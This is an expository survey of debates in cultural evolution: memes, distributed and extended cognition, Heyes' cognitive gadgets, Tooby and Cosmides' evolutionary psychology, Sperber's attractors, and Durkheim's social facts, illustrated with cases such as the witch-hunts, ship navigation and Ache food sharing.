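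The anthropologist Adam Kuper objects that an idea about God cannot be separated from the other ideas of a particular religion. Similarly, nobody can believe the theory of relativity without understanding a good deal of other physics. Dawkins raised the problem himself when he asked whether a symphony was one meme or whether each movement, phrase or chord was a separate meme.

He answered by defining the unit according to how people pass things on. A broadcaster once used a phrase from Beethoven's Ninth Symphony as its call sign, so that phrase counts as a meme. He proposed that two beliefs are separate memes if some people hold only the first and others hold only the second. If almost everyone who holds one also holds the other, it is convenient to treat them as a single meme. Other defenders add that genes also depend on their context, since the same stretch of DNA can have different effects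 in different organisms.

Researchers could carry out Dawkins' test, for example by asking believers about hell and forgiveness. But the results may differ between countries and centuries, so they would have to find out who believes what before they could identify the memes.

Dennett's later definition makes these problems less pressing. *The "Thinking Meme" Meme* (2021) quotes it as a "way of behaving (roughly) that can be copied, transmitted, remembered, taught". This covers pronouncing a word, making a pot, and skills that can be learned only with a teacher and a lot of effort. A way of behaving need not have clear boundaries or a single source, and people need not copy it exactly.

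According to *Mental Evolution*, the looser definition makes Dennett's position difficult to distinguish from that of researchers such as Richerson and Boyd, who reject the word "meme". The definition also doesn't specify when two people are doing things in the same way. They will usually agree on this for spelling but often disagree for fashion. Where they disagree, chance may explain a style's success better than selection does.

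### Does "selfish" add anything?

Suppose two scientists propose a hypothesis, their colleagues test it, and after twenty years most of the field accepts it. In the language of memes, the hypothesis beat its rivals, and Dawkins suggests measuring its success by counting citations. In ordinary language, scientists accepted it because it made good predictions and fitted what they already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both accounts describe the same process. Only the word "selfish" suggests that scientists have lost control of their beliefs. To explain why the hypothesis was fitter than its rivals, a defender of memes would have to list the scientists' reasons for accepting it.

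Describing ideas as memes is useful when those reasons do not fully explain how an idea spreads. If two hypotheses have equally good evidence, but one fits into a sentence and the other takes an hour to explain, more scientists will hear of the short one. The field will then lean towards it, even if each scientist judges sensibly what they hear.

In *Comment on Boudry*, Dennett (2018) discusses the equation E=mc². He accepts that physicists' reasons explain its place in science and that the meme perspective adds very little there. But most people who know the equation have only a vague idea what it means, and it appears on T-shirts while Newton's F=ma does not. Dennett thinks psychology, sociology and anthropology can explain this, and he sees memetics as a perspective within those fields, not a separate science.

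The philosopher Ruth Millikan is more sceptical. She accepts that human learning has side effects and mishaps, but sees no reason for these to regularly produce memes whose purposes differ from those of our genes or our own minds. Hofhuis and Boudry (2019), in *‘Viral’ Hunts?*, offer the European witch-hunts as a case where this happened. Persecutors killed tens of thousands of people between 1430 and 1750. Scholars have suggested that the hunts secretly served the church, the rich, men in general or people after money. None of these explanations fits well, because the victims' property rarely reached their persecutors, trials were expensive, and around a quarter of the victims were men. The persecutors seem to have been genuinely afraid.

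Yet their beliefs were remarkably good at keeping the trials going:

- witches supposedly met at secret gatherings called sabbats, so every suspect had accomplices to name;
- they could fly at night, so the accomplices might live far away;
- witchcraft was an exceptional crime, so the usual limits on torture did not apply.

Around 1590, one suspect in the witch trials in the region of Trier named 60 people. Inquisitors in earlier trials had usually been satisfied with up to 20 names. Hundreds of people burned at the stake, including the president of the university, Dietrich Flade, who had supervised such trials himself.

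Hofhuis and Boudry propose that no one designed this system, and that versions of the belief in witches that happened to cause more persecution survived and accumulated. Confessions would also have seemed to confirm that witches existed.

The philosopher Mary Midgley had used the same example against memes, arguing that historians needed to study what people intended. Hofhuis and Boudry agree that the persecutors' fears are essential to the explanation, but those fears do not explain why the belief took a form so well suited to spreading panic. The belief in witches supports the notion of "selfish" ideas much better than the scientific hypothesis does. But the explanation was devised after the event, and it would be more convincing if panics turned out to have been smaller where people believed in witches but not in sabbats or night flight.

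### What survives without strict copying

Memetics did not last as a separate field. *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja, 2020) reports that the *Journal of Memetics* ran from 1997 to 2005 and published only 41 original studies. Chvaja thinks supporters spent too much effort on what memes were, while researchers in the tradition of Boyd and Richerson built models and tested them. In 2019 Blackmore wrote that she might as well give up on memetics if it was the same as conventional cultural evolution theory. Her revised *Gene and Meme* (Blackmore, 2024) still presents memes as a second replicator.

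Cultural evolution can happen without replicators. Gil-White, in *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, calls it a "garden path" to look for a replicator first and apply Darwin's theory afterwards. In a 2002 model by Henrich and Boyd, individuals are bad at working out what others think, but conformity keeps the population's traditions fairly stable.

The three-person conformity model shows roughly how this works. Suppose 90% of a population follows variant A, and one newcomer in twenty mistakenly adopts the opposite of the variant they intended.

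| Strength of conformity | Share following A after one generation | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None (*D* = 0) | 86% | 50% |
| Weak (*D* = 0.3) | 88% | 75% |
| Full (*D* = 1) | 92% | 94% |

Without conformity, copying mistakes eventually eliminate the majority tradition. Full conformity preserves it, even though individuals make just as many mistakes. Accuracy still matters because less faithful copying requires stronger selection to preserve an improvement, as Henrich and Boyd acknowledge.

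Ideas can therefore still spread at the expense of the people who hold them. Fear of hell can spread without passing from parent to child word for word, as long as the child ends up frightened and later warns someone else. The claim that memes are independent of the minds they pass through is harder to defend. How far an idea spreads depends partly on what its hearers already know and fear, so anyone trying to predict its spread has to study the hearers as well as the idea.

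## Thinking that depends on other people and their tools

Other people supply things to think about, such as recipes, tunes and fears of hell. A bolder claim about culture is that they also supply part of the means of thinking, such as a method for searching one's memory or working out a ship's position. Supporters of this claim disagree about whether those means end up inside a person's head, belong partly to tools, or exist only in a group working together.

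### From doing it together to doing it alone

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued in the 1920s and early 1930s that a child's higher mental abilities appear twice, first between people and later within the child.

Suppose a four-year-old loses a mitten. Her father asks whether she had it at the playground, and she says yes. He asks about the bus, and she remembers taking the mitten off to hold her ticket. The memory is her own, but she finds it using her father's method of going through the day in order. A year later she loses a toy and asks herself the same questions aloud. Later still she asks them silently, and to anyone watching she seems to remember without help.

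Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist, saw children's talking aloud to themselves as a sign of immaturity that fades as they learn to converse. Vygotsky thought it was conversation turning into silent thought, which would mean that children do more of it when a task is hard. He reported that it almost doubled when he made drawing harder for children, for example by leaving out a pencil.

He also thought that testing children on their own missed what they could do with help. Two children might both solve problems at the level of an average eight-year-old. With some help, one might reach the level of a nine-year-old and the other that of a twelve-year-old.

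The mitten story does not show how much the father contributed, because children may start to search their memories methodically at about that age whatever adults say to them. To find out, researchers have to compare children whose parents talk to them in different ways.

### How a ship's crew finds its position

In Vygotsky's account, a person comes to do mentally what they first did with others, but navigating a large ship remains a shared activity. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) traces his study of navigation to a day in November 1980 he spent on the bridge of a US Navy ship bound for Seattle. He had gone aboard to study the people who ran its steam engines.

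His main example is a ship he calls the *Palau*. Near land, a team of up to ten people works out the ship's position, usually every three minutes:

1. Two sailors, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks between them and read the direction of each from a compass scale.
2. They report the readings by intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
3. A plotter sets each reading on a tool like a protractor and draws a line on the chart.

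If a lighthouse is due north of the ship, the ship is somewhere on the line that runs due south from the lighthouse. If a water tower is due east, the ship is also on the line that runs due west from the tower, so it must be where the two lines cross. The line from the third landmark should pass through the same point, but in practice the three lines usually form a small triangle. An error of one degree in the direction of a landmark five nautical miles away moves its line by only about 160 metres, so a plotter who sees a large triangle has reason to suspect that someone has made a mistake.

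The sailors who take the readings don't know the ship's position. The plotter can see it on the chart but has not sighted the landmarks. The plotter also does no trigonometry, because drawing lines on an accurate chart gives the same answer. The chart contains the work of surveyors who may be long dead. Hutchins argues in *Cognition in the Wild* that the organised activity has cognitive properties of its own, which differ from those of the people taking part. Penguin Random House's summary of the book contrasts this conclusion with the usual view that culture affects the thinking of individuals.

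Other cultures navigate differently. A review of Hutchins's book in Times Higher Education describes how Micronesian navigators treat their vessel as stationary and the islands as moving around it. This seems paradoxical to someone used to charts, but the navigators do reach land. Hutchins explains the Micronesian and chart-based methods as different ways of carrying out the same computation, each the result of a particular history.

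The team's results are therefore a poor guide to how well its members reason. A worse chart would make the team worse at navigating without making anyone on it less intelligent. But the study doesn't imply that the ship has beliefs or feelings, or that navigating has changed how the sailors think ashore. A sceptic can accurately describe every step as one person looking, speaking or drawing, but the description has to include who passes what to whom, because the readings would be useless to someone without a chart.

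### Can a notebook be part of a mind?

In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that when a person uses a tool, some of their thinking, and even some of their beliefs, can be outside their body. According to a note in the paper, their names are listed in order of how strongly they believed its central thesis.

Clark and Chalmers start with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. A player can rotate a shape mentally in about a second, or press a button that rotates it on the screen in about a third of that time. If an implant in the player's brain did the same job as the button, most people would count its work as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to exclude the button just because it is outside the skull.

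Their argument about beliefs compares two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook of useful information. He looks up the address and goes there too. In the philosopher Brie Gertler's reconstruction of the argument, the first premise is that the notebook's records play the same part in explaining Otto's behaviour as ordinary memories do in explaining other people's. If a belief is whatever plays that part, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, and the belief was in his notebook.

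Clark and Chalmers do not extend this to every book Otto might consult. He always has the notebook with him, can find things in it easily and trusts what it says, and he accepted the information when he wrote it down.

The usual objection is that a tool can support thought without being part of it. Someone reading at night depends on a lamp, but the lamp does none of the reading. Clark and Chalmers can answer that a lamp stores no information about what its owner is reading, whereas the notebook stores the address. Critics then point out that Otto has to look at the page and read it, and that human memories change and connect with one another in ways that notes do not. Whether these differences matter depends on how closely something must resemble ordinary memory to count as memory, and we can't determine that from the story of Otto.

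Kelly and De Block describe an intermediate position held by the philosopher Kim Sterelny. He accepts that tools and social arrangements greatly increase what people can do with their minds, and calls this support "scaffolding". He thinks a tool becomes part of a mind only in rare, extreme cases.

Both sides agree that Otto needs the notebook and that writing and numbered streets came from other people. Their dispute therefore makes little difference to how far culture explains his trip. It does affect whether destroying the notebook would be closer to injuring him than to stealing from him.

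### Cognitive gadgets

Cecilia Heyes studies abilities that people keep without tools. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2019), a summary of her book published with replies from critics, she argues that culture has shaped the mental mechanisms that most clearly distinguish humans from other animals. She calls these mechanisms cognitive gadgets. Reading is the undisputed case, since writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced genes for reading. Heyes adds imitation, language and mindreading, which is the ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to people.

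The genetic "starter kit" she describes is much like that of other apes, with some important adjustments:

- People are more tolerant of one another than their primate ancestors were and find social contact more rewarding, so children have many teachers besides their mothers.
- Newborns pay special attention to faces and voices.
- Humans learn associations faster than other apes, and have better working memory and self-control.

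Heyes uses gaze-following to explain how general learning can build a more specialised skill. A baby is drawn to faces from birth. When an adult makes eye contact and then looks away, there is often something interesting to see in that direction. The baby is rewarded for looking there, so it does so more often, without any inborn understanding of what the adult is thinking.

Imitation is harder to explain because seeing an action is usually quite unlike feeling yourself perform it. A boy can copy men who stand with their hands behind their backs, even though he can't see his own hands. Heyes proposes that children learn a link between the sight and the feel of each action by watching their own hands, looking in mirrors, moving in time with other people and seeing adults imitate them. Once they have enough links, they can copy new sequences of familiar movements.

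Experiments with adults fit this proposal. People do not usually imitate robots, but after a short training session moving in the same way as a robot, they imitated it as much as they imitated other people. In another experiment, people who had watched a sequence of key presses could reproduce it with their fingers on the same keys, but not with their hands crossed. That is the expected result if each link concerns a particular part of the body. Heyes presents the training results as support for the best available explanation. They do not prove that infants acquire their first links in the same way.

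Heyes's evidence on mindreading includes two groups of deaf people in Nicaragua. The older group learned Nicaraguan Sign Language when it had very few words for mental states. The other group, about ten years younger, learned it when it had more. The older group did worse on a test of whether they understood that someone could have a false belief. If people learned to read minds by examining their own thoughts or observing behaviour, the extra ten years should have helped. Heyes concludes that conversation about the mind is crucial, though she acknowledges that in studies without an experimental intervention, a hidden factor such as general language skill may explain part of a result.

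### Where Heyes differs from dual inheritance theory

Richerson, Boyd and Henrich usually treat the abilities people use to acquire culture as products of genetic evolution. Heyes thinks most of these abilities are themselves cultural. Borrowing an image from Thomas Aquinas, she argues that culture supplies the mind's mills (how people think) as well as its grist (what they think about).

The disagreement extends to transmission biases. Heyes thinks most selective copying, in people and other animals, comes from ordinary learning and attention. An observer learns more from whichever individual holds its attention. Even red-footed tortoises, which live alone in the wild, can learn from one another in a laboratory. She considers the use of explicit rules about whom to trust distinctively human. One such rule is to copy people who grew up with computers. People learn these rules from others,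 and the rules differ between societies. Fijians, for example, are less likely than Westerners to seek advice from people with more formal education.

If this is right, the strength of conformity in Boyd and Richerson's model could itself be a tradition that changes over a few generations, rather than a fixed feature of human psychology. Human abilities would also be less secure than most people assume. Heyes points out that a war or an epidemic could destroy the means of acquiring know-how as well as the know-how itself.

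### What would count against the theory

Heyes's main test compares what a child can do with the information available to that child. If the child's surroundings provide too little information to explain an ability (psychologists call this poverty of the stimulus), genes probably supply the rest. If there is plenty of information, and the ability varies with the teaching and conversation children receive, culture is the better explanation. Imitation in newborns would count against the theory, though researchers have disputed for decades whether newborns can imitate. It would also count against the theory if infants and apes understood false beliefs in the same way as adults, since neither group has had conversations about the mind. Some eye-tracking experiments suggest that infants and apes anticipate what a mistaken person will do, but Heyes replies that simpler processes could produce those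 results.

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the poverty of the stimulus famous as an argument about language. Children hear a limited sample of sentences, yet they acquire a grammar that lets them understand and produce sentences they have never heard. Chomsky concluded that some knowledge of grammar must be inborn. Heyes answers that the sample is richer than Chomsky supposed. Adults often correct children's grammatical mistakes, and children use the corrections. Computer simulations have also learned complex constructions through general sequence learning, without built-in grammar.

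Defenders of inborn grammar can accept all of this and say that it concerns how people use language, not the underlying knowledge. Heyes herself doubts that evidence can still settle the dispute. Language is therefore a weaker case for her theory than imitation, where the rival explanations make different predictions about training.

Heyes also argues that culture could begin without innate imitation, contrary to a common assumption, because none of the experiences that build the links between sight and feel requires a child to imitate already. A baby can watch its own hand or be copied by its mother. Lindsey Powell, a commentator on the book, accepts this but suggests that adults copy babies simply because humans evolved to be sociable. Imitation would then depend on social experience without being designed by cultural evolution. Heyes finds the proposal interesting but is not fully convinced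 by the evidence.

Claudio Tennie, another commentator, discusses Loulis, a chimpanzee who joined four others that humans had taught to sign. Researchers reported that Loulis used 51 signs over 63 months. In later recordings he used only four signs, and Tennie doubts that he clearly learned any of them from the other chimpanzees. The case suggests that apes cannot easily pass on what humans have taught them, but it doesn't show whether Loulis lacked the human starter kit or good enough teachers.

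### Instincts, gadgets and the middle ground

Marco Del Giudice, an evolutionary psychologist, accuses Heyes of choosing evidence selectively. Her book cited a study as showing that identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins in their ability to imitate. The study found that they were more alike, and attributed about 30% of the differences between children to genes. Heyes admitted the error but said that her case rested on experiments, and that the genes might affect attention or movement in general.

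Del Giudice himself thinks we can learn little from such figures about where an ability came from. For example, genetic differences account for 40–50% of the variation in people's interest in chess and aptitude for it, yet nobody thinks humans evolved to play chess.

His more serious objection, which Dan Sperber shares, is that Heyes divides abilities too sharply into instincts and gadgets. Natural selection might have produced learning mechanisms with built-in expectations about particular subjects, which experience then adjusts. Culture can also use abilities that evolved for something else, as portraits and masks do with the ability to recognise faces.

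Heyes replies that she always meant the two terms to mark the ends of a continuum. A gadget is a mechanism shaped mostly by cultural selection, but genes still contribute to it. She complains that her critics rarely explain how to measure the contributions of genes and culture in a particular case. The complaint is fair, but her reply also makes the theory harder to refute, because a moderate genetic influence on imitation would no longer count against it. After reading a commentary by Senne Braem and Bernhard Hommel, she also found it plausible that culture partly explains the human advantage in self-control and working memory, which she had originally put in the genetic starter kit.

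Heyes's claim about how gadgets spread has the least direct support of any part of her theory. She suggests that groups whose members imitated more accurately could hunt and fight together more effectively, and so gained members or gave rise to more new groups. Olivier Morin objects that literacy, a recent and undisputed gadget, did not spread this way, and asks why social abilities should have been different. Heyes argues by elimination. An ability that does its job well must owe its design to intelligent planning, genetic selection or cultural selection. Nobody planned mindreading, and she thinks the evidence is against genetic selection as its main source. Her argument depends on how strong that evidence is, and Mesoudi still treats the origin of these abilities as an open question in his article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Heyes acknowledges that she wrote relatively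 little in her book about how cultural selection would have worked, and leaves it to others to test the idea with models and historical evidence.

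## Culture as the product of evolved minds

Heyes thinks people acquire much of the mind's machinery from others. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, defend nearly the opposite view. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) argues that natural selection gave people many mental mechanisms, each suited to a particular problem such as choosing food or keeping track of favours. They think people need these mechanisms to acquire a culture, and that the mechanisms also produce some of its content.

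### The Standard Social Science Model

Tooby and Cosmides attack a set of assumptions they call the Standard Social Science Model. They accept the two facts it starts from, that newborns everywhere have essentially the same potential and that adults in different groups think and behave differently. Many social scientists inferred from these facts that the differences, and most of what is in an adult's mind, must come from the group. On that view, newborns share little more than a general ability to learn. The anthropologist George Murdock wrote in 1932 that culture was "independent of the laws of biology and psychology".

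The sociologist Émile Durkheim granted that human nature makes social life possible, but held that it does not give social life a particular form. Tooby and Cosmides reject the second claim.

In *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023) argue that a mechanism everyone shares can produce different behaviour in different places. Their example is incest avoidance. People everywhere tend not to be sexually attracted to those they grew up with. In most places this mainly rules out brothers and sisters, but on a kibbutz, where unrelated children grew up together, it can rule out many other people too.

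### Could a general-purpose learner acquire a culture?

Tooby and Cosmides go further and claim that a mind with only a general ability to learn could not acquire a culture. A child cannot see other people's ideas, so she has to infer them from what she sees of their behaviour, but any sample of behaviour fits a huge number of explanations.

Suppose a girl wants to know when people in her village share food. She notices ten yes-or-no features of each occasion that might matter, such as whether the food is meat and whether the giver and receiver are related. Ten such features allow 1,024 kinds of occasion, and the number of possible rules about which kinds call for sharing has more than 300 digits. She can learn the right rule only if she already expects some features to matter more than others, for example kinship more than the colour of the bowl.

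Individuals also cannot learn some useful facts, such as the genetic risks of inbreeding, by trial and error in one lifetime. Natural selection could respond to those risks over thousands of generations, because people who avoided mating with close relatives had healthier children. A learner also needs standards of success, and the standards for judging whether a meal is nutritious do not help in choosing a partner. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that people are so flexible because they have more instincts than other animals.

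These arguments show that a learner needs some expectations, but not how many or how specific they must be. A general preference for simple rules would also shorten the girl's list. The computer simulations that Heyes cites learned complex constructions without built-in grammar, and language models have since learned whole languages that way, though from far more text than any child hears. Nettle and Scott-Phillips treat the idea of many specialised mechanisms as a starting assumption, which researchers can revise if it proves unproductive. Some research supports this idea. Infants seem to expect, for example, that an object will hold together and that nothing can move it without touching it.

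### The jukebox

Tooby and Cosmides use a thought experiment to show that groups can differ even if their members learn nothing from one another. They imagine that aliens replace everyone on Earth with identical jukeboxes, each of which holds thousands of songs and selects one according to its location, the date and the time. The jukeboxes in Rio all play one song while those in Beijing play another. The songs change over time, as fashions do, and a jukebox moved from Rio to Beijing switches to the local music. An observer would think each city had its own musical culture, although no jukebox has learned anything from another.

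Tooby and Cosmides call the example unrealistically extreme, but they use it to show that similarities within groups and differences between them do not prove that people learned from one another. The location and date also did not create the music, just as a drought does not create the attitudes people adopt when it begins.

In place of a single notion of culture, they distinguish three:

- **Metaculture** is what people everywhere develop because similar minds meet the same recurring features of life. Examples are grief at a loss, anger at deliberate injury and the belief that other people have minds.
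- **Evoked culture** consists of differences between groups that arise because similar minds meet different circumstances.
- **Epidemiological culture** consists of ideas that spread because people observe others and form similar ideas themselves.

Richerson and Boyd's definition of culture covers only epidemiological culture. Tooby and Cosmides expect the processes to work together. For example, a war or drought may evoke new attitudes in many people at once, and these attitudes then affect which ideas spread.

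### Sharing meat but not plants

Cosmides and Tooby (1992), in *Cognitive Adaptations for Social Exchange*, use food sharing as an example of evoked culture. Among the Ache, hunter-gatherers in eastern Paraguay, a hunter has a 40% chance of coming home with nothing on any given day. A family that depended on one hunter would often go hungry and on other days have more meat than it could eat. The fifth pound of meat is worth much less than the first, so a hunter gains by giving away part of a large kill if others feed him on his bad days. If each hunter's luck is independent, two hunters both fail on 16% of days, and five all fail on about 1%.

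Gathering plants depends less on luck, so sharing them provides little insurance and mostly transfers food from people who work harder to people who work less. Cosmides and Tooby therefore propose that people evolved to see sharing with the whole band as fair when luck matters most and unjust when effort does.

The Ache share meat with the whole band but keep plant foods mostly within the family. Because the same people do both, a difference between cultures cannot explain the contrast. They also react differently to possible shirking in hunting and in gardening. Ache men refused to tell anthropologists who the best hunters were, though they presumably knew. But at a mission camp where they grew food in a garden, people argued bitterly about who was doing their share of the work.

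Cosmides and Tooby find the same pattern between two groups in the Kalahari. The !Kung San have very unreliable supplies of food and water. They consider "stingy" a strong insult and expect a successful hunter to belittle his kill. The //Gana San keep some goats and grow a melon that stores water, which makes shortages less severe. They hoard more and have greater inequality, and wealthy men readily claim to speak for others.

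The evidence from the Ache is suggestive, but it does not rule out tradition. A community can teach its children to share meat but keep plant foods, much as Americans learn not to offer to pay the host of a dinner party. The insurance explanation also has a rival in "tolerated theft", in which people let others take food because defending it is not worth the trouble. Kaplan and Hill (1985), in *Food Sharing Among Ache Foragers*, found that their data on meat and honey fitted both tolerated theft and reciprocity.

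The Kalahari comparison involves only two groups, too few to separate the effects of circumstances from those of history. Researchers have since compared 172 societies for this purpose. Besides, the //Gana had to learn how to keep goats and grow melons. If a more secure food supply changed their attitudes to sharing, knowledge they got from other people had helped to make it secure.

### Rebuilding ideas from fragments

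Tooby and Cosmides dislike the word "transmission" even for cases where people do learn from others, because it suggests that the source is mainly responsible for the learning. Other people are usually going about their business, and the learner has to reconstruct their ideas.

Boyd and Richerson, in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, describe an example from the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who worked among the Fang in Cameroon and Gabon. The Fang believe in malevolent ghosts. Once children learn that ghosts have minds, nobody has to tell them that ghosts can see or have desires. The children infer these details from what they assume about minds in general, and Californians who believe in angels do much the same.

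Sperber's theory of attractors generalises this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that a folktale can remain stable in a population even if every storyteller changes it, as long as the changes tend towards the same version.

Shared taste can keep a recipe stable even when cooks remember it poorly. Suppose a cake recipe passes along a line of cooks, and each cook typically misremembers the amount of sugar by 20 grams, in either direction. After 25 cooks, the recipe will typically be about 100 grams away from the original. Now suppose each cook also tastes the cake and moves the recipe halfway back towards the sweetness most people like. The typical deviation from that preferred amount then settles at about 12 grams, however long the line becomes.

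Cognition and Culture's *'Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age' Book Club* describes Sperber's distinction between preservative transmission, which requires an accurate copy, and reconstructive transmission, in which people can recover the content without a particular model to copy. People must copy a telephone number accurately because they cannot work out a forgotten digit, but they can still tell a joke after forgetting its exact words.

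### Selection or transformation?

A tradition can change because some versions attract more learners, or because learners alter whatever they learn. Nettle, in *What is cultural evolution like?*, separates the two with an equation by George Price:

total change in a trait = change due to selection + average transformation

For example, half the storytellers in a town might tell a story in 200 words and the other half in 400, for an average of 300. If each has one listener, and every listener leaves out a tenth of the story when retelling it, the average falls to 270 entirely through transformation. If the listeners instead repeat the story exactly, but the short version attracts twice as many of them as the long one, the average falls to about 267 entirely through selection. Someone who knew only the averages could not tell which process had shortened the story.

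In transmission-chain experiments, each participant learns from the previous one and passes material to exactly one successor, so there is no selection. Yet Nettle reports that random material often becomes regular within about half a dozen steps. Rhythms, for instance, develop the patterns of strong and weak beats found in music. Factors outside the mind can also help determine the attractor. According to SAPIENS's *What Misspellings Reveal About Cultural Evolution*, participants in one experiment who worked under different physical constraints settled on different stable rhythms.

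These experiments show that cultural change can have a direction without selection. Because their design excludes selection, they cannot measure how much it matters outside the laboratory. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber treat selection as a special case of attraction, so their theory allows for both.

### Appeal and repetition

Attraction may explain what form a tradition takes, but people also need a reason to continue it. Morin (2016), in *How Traditions Live and Die*, points out that most of what people do and say is never repeated. He argues that traditions last because people find them appealing and encounter them many times, whereas scholars have long attributed their survival to the human gift for imitation.

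Repetition can make up for poor learning. If a child has a one in ten chance of learning a playground game each time she sees it, she has an 88% chance of learning it by the 20th time. Her playmates can also correct her mistakes. Children in many countries play games in which a touch passes on an imaginary contamination, which American children call "cooties". A child who has felt disgust soon understands the idea and can join in without knowing every detail.

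Morin's account is less convincing for processing bitter manioc, where the shorter procedure is more appealing but harmful. People must have some other reason to keep to the full procedure, such as trust in whoever taught them.

### The cognitive niche

Someone also has to think of a useful practice before it can become a tradition. Steven Pinker attributes such inventions mostly to individual intelligence. In a 1997 passage that Boyd and Richerson quote, he argues that models of cultural transmission explain how ideas become popular but not where they come from. A composer, for example, does not produce a symphony by waiting for random changes to a tune.

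Pinker attributes human success to what he and others call the cognitive niche, a way of living that depends on reasoning about cause and effect. Tooby and Cosmides trace the term to a 1987 paper by Tooby and Irven DeVore. Plants and animals need many generations to evolve better defences against being eaten, but people can work out how a defence operates and get round it within a lifetime, for example with a trap or a poison.

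Language makes this reasoning more valuable because people can share knowledge without losing it, unlike meat. A hunter who explains a trap still knows how to build it. Cooperation gives people a reason to share what they know, and when more people do so, each can learn from more discoveries and has more to reason with.

Boyd and Richerson suggest that, on this view, culture resembles a library. Librarians decide which books to keep, but a reader who wants to understand why a novel is good has to study how its author wrote it. Similarly, a researcher who wants to understand a clever tool should study the minds of its inventors.

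### No module for kayaks

Boyd and Richerson agree that people could not learn from one another without an information-rich evolved psychology, but they deny that this psychology contains ready-made solutions for every habitat. They imagine someone on an Arctic beach trying to make a kayak from driftwood and seal skins. Most people know roughly what a kayak looks like, but they would almost certainly fail to make one.

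Arctic hunters needed a boat fast enough to get close to seals. Their kayaks could travel at up to seven knots and withstand rough, freezing seas, though some weighed less than 15 kilograms. A builder had to choose the shape of the frame, the way to join its parts, the kind and sex of animal to use for the skin, and the season in which to kill it. Even ten such choices with five options each would allow nearly ten million designs.

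Boyd and Richerson thus use Tooby and Cosmides's argument about the number of possibilities against them. An inherited mechanism for building kayaks would narrow the choices, but environments vary too much and change too quickly for natural selection to produce one. People with the same kind of mind also have to learn to make snow houses, oil lamps and waterproof clothing, or, elsewhere, dugout canoes and blowguns. People kept the details of kayak building in their heads and passed them on for at least 80 generations.

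Boyd and Richerson contrast this with baboons in a thought experiment. If someone moved a group from the wetlands of the Okavango Delta to the Namibian desert, they expect that it would soon behave much like the baboons already there, because baboons inherit most of the knowledge they need.

Even exceptional inventors depend on earlier ones. John Harrison spent 37 years developing clocks accurate enough to find a ship's longitude. Boyd and Richerson consider his contribution unusually large, but he relied on the established craft of clockmaking and borrowed tricks from other technologies. Boyd and Richerson accept that inventions are not random, so their disagreement with Pinker is mainly about how much one person can achieve and how well people can judge which improvements work.

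### Evolved minds and rich traditions

Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, argue that rich and varied traditions depend on an evolved psychology and are not evidence against it. People can sustain such traditions only because their minds can interpret and respond to what others do. But psychology alone cannot predict which traditions people will have.

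The jukebox analogy leaves out too much. Learning to read changes the mind itself by reusing brain circuits that evolved for recognising objects. People also influence one another, so two communities that differ only slightly today may have very different traditions in a few decades. Traditions such as writing change the circumstances of everyone who comes later. Nettle and Heintz conclude that culture is always both evoked and epidemiological. For example, a child learns the language of the people around her, but she can do so only because her mind is suited to learning languages.

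Kinship terms vary greatly between societies, and some languages use the same word for a brother and for a father's brother's son. Yet the systems in use are a tiny fraction of the logically possible ones. No known system has a single term for both sons and mothers-in-law, and none distinguishes nieces from nephews without also distinguishing sisters from brothers. Nettle and Heintz think people everywhere favour distinctions that help to predict how relatives will treat one another, while local history affects which distinctions a language marks.

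A similar pattern appears in law. Western participants who saw lists of offences from unfamiliar ancient Sumerian and premodern Chinese legal codes could predict which offences carried heavier punishments much better than chance, so the codes were not arbitrary.

Nettle and Heintz also discuss family size, where copying and individual circumstances are hard to separate. The average education of the people a woman knows predicts her fertility behaviour or intentions, even after allowing for her own education. This suggests that women influence one another, though they may also choose friends with similar plans. Nettle and Heintz think women respond both to their own circumstances and to the example and expectations of others.

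Expectations are a serious omission from Tooby and Cosmides's original chapter, which never uses the word "norm" in its 119 pages. A hunter may share meat because he thinks it fair, or because his neighbours would think badly of him if he did not. In the second case, he has to know what they expect.

### The remaining disagreement

Nettle and Heintz admit it is a truism that minds shape traditions. The claim is compatible with almost any result, so its value depends on what it explains in particular cases. Danvers, a psychologist who reported on a debate between Cosmides and Henrich, found that the two agreed on the broad approach. Cosmides thought they were more likely to disagree about the origin of a specific behaviour.

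The two approaches differ partly because they have different purposes. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich mainly want to explain how people adapted to so many habitats, whereas Nettle and Heintz want to identify the mental mechanisms behind particular traditions. In *Cultural Selection*, Lewens shows how to combine the approaches in explanations that draw on both selection and attraction.

But researchers also have an unresolved factual dispute about how critically people learn. According to the theory of transmission biases, people often copy the majority or the prestigious with little scrutiny of the content. Nettle and Heintz expect more "epistemic vigilance", meaning that people consider whether a claim is plausible and whether the speaker is competent and honest. If people mostly copy, a false rumour should spread readily when a prestigious person repeats it or most people already believe it.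 If they are vigilant, it should spread mainly when they find it compelling or when believing it suits their goals.

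## Can a tradition be explained from the minds that carry it?

Even if researchers settled how far people copy uncritically and how far they are vigilant, it would still be unclear whether knowing how individuals learn is enough to explain a tradition. Sociologists and philosophers argued about this long before anyone modelled cultural evolution. More recently, psychologists and linguists have studied part of the problem with mathematics and experiments.

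### Social facts and the superorganic

Durkheim argued in *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895) that sociology has its own subject matter, social facts, which are ways of acting, thinking and feeling that exist outside any one person and put pressure on everyone. Nobody forces a French trader to speak French or accept francs, but he could hardly do business otherwise, and he invented neither the language nor the currency. Durkheim concluded that sociologists should look for the cause of a social fact in earlier social facts, not in individual minds. He compared society to bronze, which is hard although the copper and tin in it are soft.

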